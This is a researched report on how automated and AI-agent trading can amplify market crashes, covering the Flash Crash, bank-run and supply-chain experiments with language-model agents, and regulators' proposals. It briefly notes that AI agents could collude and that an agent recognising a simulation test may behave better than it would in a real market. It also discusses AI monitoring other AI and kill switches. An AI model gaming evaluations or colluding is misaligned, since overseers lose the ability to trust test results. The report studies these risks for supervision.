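Some automated selling ignores the price even when no loan is involved. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in US shares. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a fixed algorithm, not an AI agent, set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

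Volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose a rule sets aSELL target of 9% of each minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the target is 900. If nervous traders resell the same contracts to one another and volume rises to 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report by two US regulators, which gives this sequence:

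| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program started selling in an already volatile market |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders had dwindled to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level early that day, and the exchange paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and began to recover |
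| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop |

The fall spread because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, reached the market when hardly anyone was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. In the trading experiment described earlier, ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents had all placed orders to sell TSMC automatically at around $440. With real money, those orders could have had the same effect.

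Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's E-mini trades on that day and the three days before it. They identified intermediaries, traders who buy and sell all day without building up large positions, and divided them into high-frequency traders and slower market makers. Both groups bought some contracts as the price fell, but together they never held more than 6,000, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

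The high-frequency traders kept trading as they had on previous days. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. Both findings can be true because high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell from one second to the next, which does little harm on a normal day but could add to selling pressure when buyers are scarce.

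The selling program wasn't the only cause either. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), written by a member of one of the regulators, also points to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers that afternoon. The five-second pause probably helped end the fall, because traders could submit new orders while no trades took place. The timing fits this explanation, but a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause.

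### Forced selling since then

Cryptocurrency exchanges automatically close a customer's leveraged position when losses use up most of the deposit. On 10 October 2025, after Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of these positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, and a smaller coin, ATOM, briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on one exchange, as CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports.

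Amberdata's *how 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts only $9.89 billion of closed positions, but shows that 70% of the selling happened in 40 minutes. The main cause is still disputed, according to SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, and the possibilities include a deliberate attack and excessive leverage. Wright argues in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed a severe test, because the damage didn't spread as it had in 2022. Wright isn't neutral, as an executive at a company that runs trading venues, but a violent fall in price is indeed different from a wider financial collapse.

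Leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of the daily return on shares, also have to sell after a fall. Suppose a fund that promises double the return has $100 of investors' money and $200 of shares. If shares fall 5%, it has $90 of investors' money and $190 of shares, so it must sell $10 of shares to hold twice its investors' money again. 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026) reports that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares on 5 November 2026, when the market fell steeply. That was the most in Morgan Stanley's data, which go back to 2007.

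There seems to be no documented case of AI agents causing or worsening a market crash in 2026 or earlier. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports a warning from the Bank's deputy governor that agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison. Agents' role in a crash might be hard to recognise, because a record of forced sales doesn't show what kind of software chose the positions.

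### Why calm markets can still crash

Defenders of automated trading reply that it has usually made markets work better by making it easier to buy and sell and by narrowing the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads on the New York Stock Exchange, especially for large companies.

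This is good evidence about ordinary days, but it doesn't show that crashes have become less likely. In Thurner's simulation, the same funds kept the market calm by buying when they had room to borrow and caused crashes by selling when they had none. The E-mini's intermediaries could likewise handle the normal flow of orders with small holdings, but they couldn't absorb a sale many times larger. Narrow spreads show that small trades are cheap, but not how much traders would buy if everyone else were selling.

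A short record can't settle the question either. A market with a 10% chance of a crash each year has a 59% chance of going five years without one, and the calm may encourage investors to borrow more.

### Leaving because others might leave

A run can start even if investors haven't borrowed. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Each had reason to leave before the others because withdrawals weakened the bank for those who stayed.

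Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested AI investors in a fund with the same problem. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to leave early. Anyone who leaves gets $1, but to pay it the fund has to sell $1.25 of its assets. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

dollars, where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1.

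Suppose θ is 0.6. An investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody leaves, $1.00 if 20 others leave, and 79 cents if all 29 others do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both equilibria. Both exist when θ is between one-half and just over three-quarters. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

After 500,000 practice rounds, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who expected each of the others to flip a coin would do the same. The language-model investors all ran on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which is now old. They agreed outside the middle range, but inside it some left and others stayed, despite identical instructions. Some expected the rest to choose the better equilibrium, some expected them to play safe, and some treated their choices as a coin flip.

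The researchers then made the fund's return risky. The fund now earned the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language model's choices hardly changed, because it calculated the average payoff. But the Q-learners began to leave the fund even when θ was so high that staying was better whatever the others did.

Bad luck had discouraged the learners from staying, much as it discouraged Dou's speculators from trading aggressively. After each round, a learner's new score for its action is 90% of the old score plus 10% of what it just earned. Suppose θ is 0.8 and staying has a score of $1.60, its true average if nobody leaves. Five failures in a row would cut the score to 94 cents, below the certain $1 from leaving. Such a streak is rare, but training is long. If it comes late in training, when the learner rarely experiments, the score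 may never recover. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. When the learner leaves, the others also earn less by staying.

Both kinds of investor faced the same rules, but the Q-learners had only their past earnings to go on, while the language model could work out the payoffs from a written formula. It couldn't work out from the formula what the others would do. When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, the language-model investors all reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and their behaviour closely matched the theory. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability* (2025), Kazinnik describes the choice between the two kinds of AI as a trade-off between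 stability and predictability.

Language models did much worse when a run could build up over time. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. In one game, 15 depositors chose over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. The bank failed 77% of the time. In a similar game, lenders chose whether to renew a company's loans, and the company defaulted 83% of the time.

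Anand's investors each decided once, so they couldn't react to one another's departures, whereas Fu's depositors saw the bank's finances worsen after each round of withdrawals. Fu's design may also have encouraged runs, because agents stated a probability of withdrawing and the software then used it to draw the action at random. A depositor who puts the chance at only 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, and even a few early withdrawals can alarm the others. When depositors could form coalitions whose members agreed to stay, the failure rate dropped to 26%. These agreements worked best if many agents joined early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals.

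### From four crates of beer to sixty-eight

Supply chains can amplify a small change without any loans or fear of a run. The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each sees only the orders it receives and decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, in the factory's case, how much to brew.

Suppose customers have been buying four crates a week, every firm keeps a week's worth of orders in stock, and deliveries are immediate. Demand then rises to eight. The retailer orders 12 crates, eight to replace what it sells and four to build up its stock. By the same rule, the wholesaler orders 20, the distributor orders 36 and the factory brews 68. The next week customers buy eight again. The retailer now orders eight and the wholesaler four, while the distributor and the factory have so much stock that they order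 and brew nothing.

This is the bullwhip effect. Delivery delays make it worse, because people tend to forget what they have already ordered and order it again. Language-model agents make the same mistake, according to research cited in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play the game for 25 weeks, with the same model in all four roles. They repeated it 30 times for each model, always with the same customer demand:

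| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in any run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than those of student teams, and untrained Qwen's were 77% lower. But a company using GPT-5 mini could have paid more than twice the average in an unlucky run. Even when customers bought exactly four crates every week, untrained Qwen agents' orders varied from run to run. The agents created this variation themselves and the supply chain amplified it, so orders varied more the further a firm was from the customer.

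Asking the model for 100 answers and using the most common one didn't help, which suggests that the problem was a poor ordering policy rather than random errors. Reinforcement learning helped a lot when all four roles trained one shared model on the whole chain's experience. But extreme orders persisted when each firm trained its own model on its own costs, as independent companies would probably have to.

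A simple spending limit also reduced average costs, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama. Borrowing limits drove the crash among the three funds because they forced funds to place the kind of panicked order that a spending limit prevents.

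## What can market supervisors and rule-makers do?

A precaution that protects one bank can make a market less stable when every bank adopts it, as in the simulation where lenders all cut their leverage limits in volatile periods. Supervisors therefore have to judge a rule by what happens when thousands of agents respond to it at once. Most existing rules predate AI agents, and officials spent much of 2026 asking whether those rules are enough.

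### What officials said in 2026

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She raised, as a question for research, the possibility of market-wide guardrails in case faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. These would be similar to circuit breakers, which halt or slow trading after a large price move, or kill switches, which turn a system off. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, went further and listed them among measures under consideration. Seers also noted that the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

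Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In November he warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski, 2026). A year earlier, he had told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Commons, 2025).

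The committee published its own assessment on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than firms and regulators can respond, even if every agent works as intended. In the Bank's survey of financial firms, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.

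The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally but can't make law, published 12 draft practices for firms in June. They cover matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, warned the G20 in an August letter about risks from the most advanced AI models. The blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that the letter was about cyberattacks and didn't call autonomous agents a systemic risk.

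Very little of this is a rule that anyone has to follow:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Halt in US share trading after a 7% fall | In force |
| EU requirement that firms can cancel all their algorithms' orders at once | In force |
| The FSB's 12 practices | Published as a draft in June 2026; not binding |
| UK rules for payments by AI agents | Treasury consultation planned as of June 2026 |
| Simulations of herding by AI agents | Central banks are experimenting |
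| Market-wide limits or kill switches for faulty AI | Raised as a question |
| Public policy goals in agents' objectives | Raised as a question |

### Stopping the market, or slowing it

A trading halt gives investors time to notice that prices have fallen too far and to place orders to buy. US exchanges stop share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A pause of only five seconds probably helped in the Flash Crash of 2010.

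However, a known limit for halting trading gives traders a reason to hurry. Suppose the market is down 6% and a fund has to raise $10 million today. If it waits and trading stops at 7%, it may be unable to sell, so it sells now and pushes the price closer to the limit. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that a halt can make large price movements more likely in this way.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, each time reaching the second within minutes of reopening, and the regulator suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the narrow gap between the limits probably made the rush to sell worse. The US market hit its 7% limit on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next limit, at 13%.

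AI agents can calculate exactly how far prices are from a limit and act within seconds, so they might rush to trade before a halt more than people do. A halt might also help less when the traders are agents. It works by letting traders reconsider and new buyers arrive, but a thousand agents with the same model and the same news may well reach the same decision after 15 minutes as before.

A kill switch for a single faulty model would let everyone else keep trading, but to use it, a supervisor would have to know which orders came from that model. Switching the model off would stop its buying as well as its selling, and leave its owners with unmanaged investments.

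Periodic batch auctions slow trading all the time instead of stopping it in an emergency. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, then fills them together at a single price. Suppose bad news cuts a share's value from $100 to $99. In a continuous market, the fastest seller can sell to somebody who hasn't yet withdrawn a $100 bid, so traders have reason to pay for even a millisecond's advantage. In a batch auction, everyone who sells in the same interval gets the same price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed such auctions in 2015 to end this race for speed.

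Experiments described earlier partly support batch auctions. Prices in Scarf's three-good economy circled in a continuous auction but came close to equilibrium when a computer cleared all the markets together. But a computer also cleared the orders of Ouyang and Sui's language-model traders at one price each period, and many of them still produced bubbles. Batching removes the reward for being first, but it can't supply buyers if nearly every agent wants to sell.

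### Limits on borrowing and taxes on trading

Leverage limits weaken the feedback that drives a crash. In the earlier example, forced sales by three funds at a leverage of 5 added $1.20 to each dollar of decline. At a leverage of 2, each fund would have to sell only a quarter as many shares. Their sales would then add 30 cents to each dollar of decline, so the fall would soon die out.

A leverage limit has to be in place before prices start falling, since tightening it during a fall forces the sales it is meant to prevent. US rules already stop most investors from borrowing more than half the price of a share from a broker when they buy it, but large funds can get more leverage through derivatives. A leverage limit also doesn't prevent sales by agents that haven't borrowed.

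A transaction tax discourages trades with a small expected gain. An agent that expects to make 0.3% on a share won't buy it if the tax is 0.5%. This would reduce rapid switching between strategies, but a fund facing a margin call would still have to sell, and the tax would also fall on bargain hunters whose purchases might end a crash. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991. Steven Umlauf found in 1993 that about 60% of trading in the most active Swedish shares moved to London after the tax doubled in 1986, and that volatility didn't fall. Software could move even more easily, so a national tax on AI agents' trades would probably raise little revenue and do little to stabilize markets.

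### A simulation of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares several remedies in one simulated market. AI agents manage money for many clients, who can hold cash and shares in 20 large US companies. The agents are simple rules rather than language models, but Kohli set many of their features from real data. The simulation generates the shares' underlying returns by reshuffling blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022.

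Each agent's view of a share combines a part common to all models, a part specific to its provider, a part specific to the client, and a tendency to extend recent returns. It acts on a new view only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. Separately, an automatic risk check runs every day. Half the agents have a volatility target and hold a fraction

min(1, target volatility / measured volatility)

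of their usual shares. If the target is 12% and measured volatility rises to 24%, the agent sells half. Three in ten agents also halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. All these sales push prices down, which can raise measured volatility and trigger more sales.

With very many clients, the number of independent views among them is

*n* = 1 / ((1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)).

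Here *h* is the client-specific share of the variation in views, ρ is the share of the remainder that all models have in common, and *H* is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli sets *h* to 0.4 and uses Ross and colleagues' estimate of 0.48 for ρ. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* about 0.66. The result is 2.0 independent views, however many clients there are. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the number would rise only to 3.5.

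Concentration on a few providers didn't make extreme selling worse, even though the agents were so similar. Agents usually buy one share by selling another, so when they agree, they mostly move money between shares. This crowds clients into the same companies but has little effect on the market as a whole. Market-wide losses came from the automatic risk checks, which made many agents sell everything at once.

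Kohli measures extreme selling by how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days, using the drop exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed this risk.

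The table shows the effects of several remedies when agents managed 5% of the market. Client welfare is the average yearly return after deductions for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Extreme selling | Client welfare per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spread clients evenly over ten providers | no change | +0.03 points |
| Make advice much more personal | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Add strong random noise to views | +12% | −2.26 points |
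| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 points |
| Limit the agents' share of trading | −35% | no change |
| Last three together | −63% | +0.36 points |

The limit on trading caps the agents' combined net orders at 10% of a day's normal volume when they exceed 20%. It was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% with the other two measures in place, because the agents seldom all sold together. Further tests did not settle whether using all three measures made clients better off, but they showed no clear downside.

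The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli explains that slower trading can't stop every agent from seeing the same rise in volatility, but it can reduce the further losses that a large sale causes.

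Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the three measures in place, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though this figure is very uncertain. In the 2008 replay, the agents sold early and bought back before the lowest point, so the final fall was slightly smaller than without them.

### How much policy can a simulation support?

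Calibration makes a simulation's inputs realistic, but it can't show that the simulation contains the right mechanisms. The market in Kohli's simulation crashes because of risk checks that Kohli built into it, and there is no large body of data yet on how many AI agents use such rules. The simulation represents other investors only as a formula for how orders move prices. In a real market, some would buy when they saw the agents selling too cheaply, and others would sell before the agents did to profit from the fall.

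Kohli tested 14 alternative assumptions, including different levels of market turnover and price impact, and the three measures together still cut extreme selling by 59% to 70%. The result therefore seems robust to changes in these settings, but every test used the same model structure, so it might not hold under a different one.

The most important structural assumption is that a provider's model shapes an agent's views but not its risk rules. If language models also choose when to sell, copies of one model may choose similar rules, and using more providers could then make the rules more varied. The ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents all set similar automatic orders to sell TSMC, which hints at this, although they could also read one another's messages. The finding that spreading clients over more providers doesn't reduce market-wide selling might therefore not hold for agents like these.

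The evidence on crowding is also weaker than Kohli's summary suggests. In the simulation, more personal advice reduced price distortions between shares by 10% to 15%, but spreading clients over more providers reduced them by only 1% to 5%, which could be chance. The results are therefore better evidence that similar views cause crowding than that more providers would reduce it.

Older evidence is consistent with the main result. Kohli notes that in October 1987 investors had $60 billion to $90 billion under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold shares as prices fell. This evidence and the simulation probably justify asking firms what automatic selling rules their agents use and testing varied settings on a small scale, but they don't justify promising a 63% reduction in any real market.

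### Should rules require a variety of models?

Variety helps when agents compete for something scarce, because groups making opposite choices can offset one another. But in Johnson's experiment it helped only when there was enough capacity. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, a mixture of six models formed bubbles in about half the runs, though four of the six never did so when used alone. If that market had been running calmly on one of those four, a rule requiring variety could have made it unpredictable.

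Counting vendors is also a poor way to measure variety, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A rule that forced some firms onto weaker models would leave those firms with worse tools and might not benefit the market.

The case for having several providers is much stronger as protection against one of them failing. Kohli simulated false bad news that reached only one provider's agents. The news pushed the market down by about 1.1% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.2% when it served 10%. When the false news reached every provider, the number of providers made no difference. It therefore makes sense to require important firms to have a backup that doesn't depend on their main model, which would also help with outages and bad updates.

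Varying the rules for when agents sell looks like a more promising way to limit market-wide selling than varying their models. In a long decline, however, a client whose agent waits for a 20% loss before selling loses more than one whose agent sells after a 10% loss. Kohli's welfare figure is an average over clients, so it doesn't show who would bear these extra losses. Supervisors could let clients choose from a range of settings and step in only if most chose similar ones.

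### Who is acting for whom?

Supervisors need records to check whether agents have similar settings or models. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The committee also found unresolved questions about who is liable and who pays compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong.

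European firms already report which of their algorithms made an investment decision, but each firm chooses its own codes, so the reports may not show that two banks rely on the same language model. A more useful record would include the model and its version, the owner, the limits on the agent's authority and any automatic selling rules. Supervisors could then find every agent affected by a faulty update and measure whether agents that use the same model trade more alike than agents that use different ones.

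Such records are sensitive because speculators could learn from a leak at what price thousands of agents will sell. Kohli proposes that platforms combine their totals using encryption and add a little random noise, so that a supervisor sees only the sum. With ten million clients, a trading limit based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on many ordinary days. The totals would show that agents were selling together, but a supervisor would still need individual records to find out why.

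Supervisors can also test how agents behave under stress in a simulated market. The Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with this in Project Logos, in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. Breeden said the work could show which design features lead agents to herd. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank cited such work when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

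Simulations can reveal dangers that don't appear in past data. They are easy to repeat, and they need to be repeated, because runs of Saxena's six-model market that started identically turned out very differently. A result may also no longer hold after a vendor updates a model. An agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would in a real market, so passing a simulation is weaker evidence than failing one.

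### Keeping agent markets partly separate

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how far a crash among AI agents can spread. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. A sandbox is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues expect a very permeable sandbox to emerge by accident unless somebody designs a less permeable one.

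One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday flat for their owners on the same dates. One gives way and receives agent currency from the other, which it can later spend on something its owner cares about more. People would oversee the points where agent currency is exchanged for ordinary money. If the agent currency collapsed overnight, they could slow the exchange while shops and banks carried on.

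Supervisors could also require agents to pass tests in a sealed sandbox before entering a high-risk sector. But as Tomašev and colleagues accept, a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy real things for real people. The separation would also weaken if owners treated agent currency as savings or borrowed against it. If holders expected a limit on exchanging the currency, they would have a reason to exchange it beforehand, just as traders have a reason to sell before an expected trading halt.

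A single company can't decide how permeable the boundary between the agent economy and the rest of the economy will be. A platform that restricts its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't, so some authority would have to coordinate the restrictions. Some financial institutions have already limited outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter, but they acted separately and didn't set a common boundary. Nobody has tested the proposed framework at scale. The crypto crash of October 2025 gives it a little support, because heavy losses there didn't cause a wider financial collapse, but crypto markets are less separate from the rest of finance than the agent economy would be under the proposal.

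### When there is no time to ask a person

Human approval works for decisions that are rare and slow, such as letting an agent borrow or installing a new model, but it can't work for every trade. If a firm's agents send 1,000 orders a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the firm needs 500 people checking without a break. Those people would probably still approve most orders that contribute to a crash, because each order looks reasonable by itself.

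Breeden called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions, and Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect real-time human oversight often to be impossible. They conclude that guardrails must be in place in advance. A person could approve an agent's budget, its maximum position and the conditions under which it must stop, and software could then enforce those limits on every order. A simple spending limit reduced costs in the supply-chain experiment described earlier.

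The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes another substitute, AI that monitors other AI. A monitoring system can read every order, but if it runs on the same model as the trading agents, it may make the same mistakes. It should use a different model or, where possible, fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement.

Slower trading can also give people time to intervene. If an agent spreads a large sale over five days, as in Kohli's simulation, a manager can stop it after the first day. This wouldn't suit a fund that must repay a loan by the afternoon, but most long-term savers don't need to sell within seconds. After an automatic halt, the firm could require a person to find out what went wrong before the agent trades again.

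## What does testing agents one at a time miss?

A person who approves an agent's budget and trading limits is judging that agent alone, and developers have mostly tested models the same way. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) used a traffic simulation to show that this can miss failures that arise when agents interact. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian ones, under which they pull over to the left. Either convention works among drivers who share it. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without the special training.

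### Safe agents and safe populations

Showing that one agent is safe doesn't show that a population of agents is safe. A test of one agent holds its surroundings fixed and checks how it responds, but in a market those surroundings include other agents that react to it. As the price fell, the three borrowing funds described earlier all sold in the same way. This did little damage when only one fund did it, but caused a crash when all three did.

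Agents that fail individual tests can also form a market that works well. Gode and Sunder's random traders would have failed any test of individual skill, yet their markets captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

Some properties carry over from agents to groups. If no agent can spend more than $100 a day, a thousand agents can't spend more than $100,000 a day, however they respond to one another. But price stability isn't a property of any single agent, because it depends on how the agents' choices combine.

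Small errors can also build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and checked whether it could still answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which might look acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. A trading agent that reads a summary of a summary of a company's accounts could have the same problem.

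The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond's report, which sorts group failures by what the agents want:

- In miscoordination, agents share a goal and still fail to reach it, like the two drivers.
- In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. An assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels most of them later is convenient for its owner, but if everybody has one, hardly anybody can get a table.
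- In collusion, agents cooperate when other people need them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse, because they would pursue their owners' separate interests more effectively.

Several of the risk factors they list are familiar from markets, including private information, reliance on a few models, and feedback loops. Another is selection, which is hard to test for because much of it happens after release. If owners keep the agents that earn the most and drop the rest, the population can become more aggressive even though no agent has changed since passing its test.

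### When the best-informed agent wins everything

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested two predictions about groups of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiments, which makes it harder to pick a favourable test afterwards.

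In one experiment, three agents bet on random draws after receiving clues. One agent's clues were always right, another's were right 90% of the time, and the third's 75%. Agents that bet on the correct outcome shared the pool in proportion to their stakes. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect clues held at least 99.9% of the money in each of the five markets.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose two agents each have $100 to bet on a coin toss. One knows the result. The other has a clue that is right 90% of the time, so it puts $90 on the side the clue indicates and $10 on the other. The informed agent collects $105 of the $200 pool if the clue is right and $182 if it is wrong. If both keep betting all their money this way, after 40 rounds the informed agent will typically have over 400,000 times as much as the other.

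Both agents bet sensibly on what they know, and neither is trying to take over the market, so testing either one alone would probably reveal no problem. But the result depends on Qian's rules. Agents staked all their wealth in every round, though real traders can hold some back, and no new agents could enter.

Qian also expected two agents with identical clues to end up equally rich. In two of the four markets where a comparison was possible, one ended up much richer than the other. The agents tended to bet everything on one outcome, so a single bet that differed by chance could ruin one of them permanently.

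### A group that moves all at once

In the other experiment, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 represented the behaviour an overseer wants, and choosing it earned a bonus. Position 12 represented the behaviour a badly designed incentive encourages, and a competing reward rose as agents moved closer to it. Agents also earned a little extra for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of payments and ran each eight times. The table shows the agents' average distance from position 0, so zero means full compliance.

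| Bonus at position 0 | Position 12 pays 3 | Position 12 pays 8.4 | Position 12 pays 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

The agents bunched together in every run. When the bonus exceeded the best pay elsewhere, all 20 chose position 0 in every round that Qian measured. When it was lower, they usually gathered at or near position 12. Chance mattered most when the two payments were fairly close. With a bonus of 6 against a reward of 8.4, seven of eight groups with the same starting set-up ended up far from position 0, and the other almost exactly on it.

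An overseer who expected gradual change would misread these groups. If position 12 pays 8.4 and the overseer raises the bonus from 2 to 6, behaviour barely improves, so the overseer may give up just short of a bonus that would have worked. Trusting a perfect compliance record is a more dangerous mistake. With a bonus of 18, compliance is perfect whether position 12 pays 3 or 8.4, so the record doesn't show that the margin has shrunk from 15 to 9.6. When position 12 pays 24, most groups leave. An overseer would learn more by raising position 12's payoff in a simulation until the group moved, which would show how much margin was left.

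The jump isn't surprising, because one agent looking for the best-paid position would switch at about the same point, and the 20 copies switch together because they are alike and face the same payments. If their owners had different costs, some would switch earlier and the group would move more gradually. Qian describes the bunching as a collapse of differences in goals, but the experiment measured only which positions the agents chose.

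This is also one author's small study of a single model in an artificial game. The theory behind it predicts a gradual response, but only in groups that stay spread out. Qian never found such a group, either in this study or in two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, and concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted the theory.

Qian suggests more broadly that interventions either tip the whole group or do nothing, but this goes further than the evidence. In follow-up runs, adding 0.5 to a bonus of 6 had no effect, while subtracting 0.5 from the setting for the competing reward made all eight groups comply. But the second change was a far bigger intervention, because it cut position 12's payoff from 8.4 to 2.4.

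### What should a population test vary?

The experiments in earlier sections suggest what to change between runs:

| What to vary | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of traders that are AI agents, or that use one model | In the minority game, a stronger model's advantage disappeared once about 13% of players used it |
| Mix of models | Six models formed bubbles together in about half of runs, though only two of them did so alone |
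| Shared information | When all the agents read the same false commentary, prices missed true value by at least five times as much as with random traders |
| Scarcity | The best group of agents for a scarce resource was among the worst for a plentiful one, and vice versa |
| Random seed, which sets the software's chance events | Identical groups ended up in opposite places |

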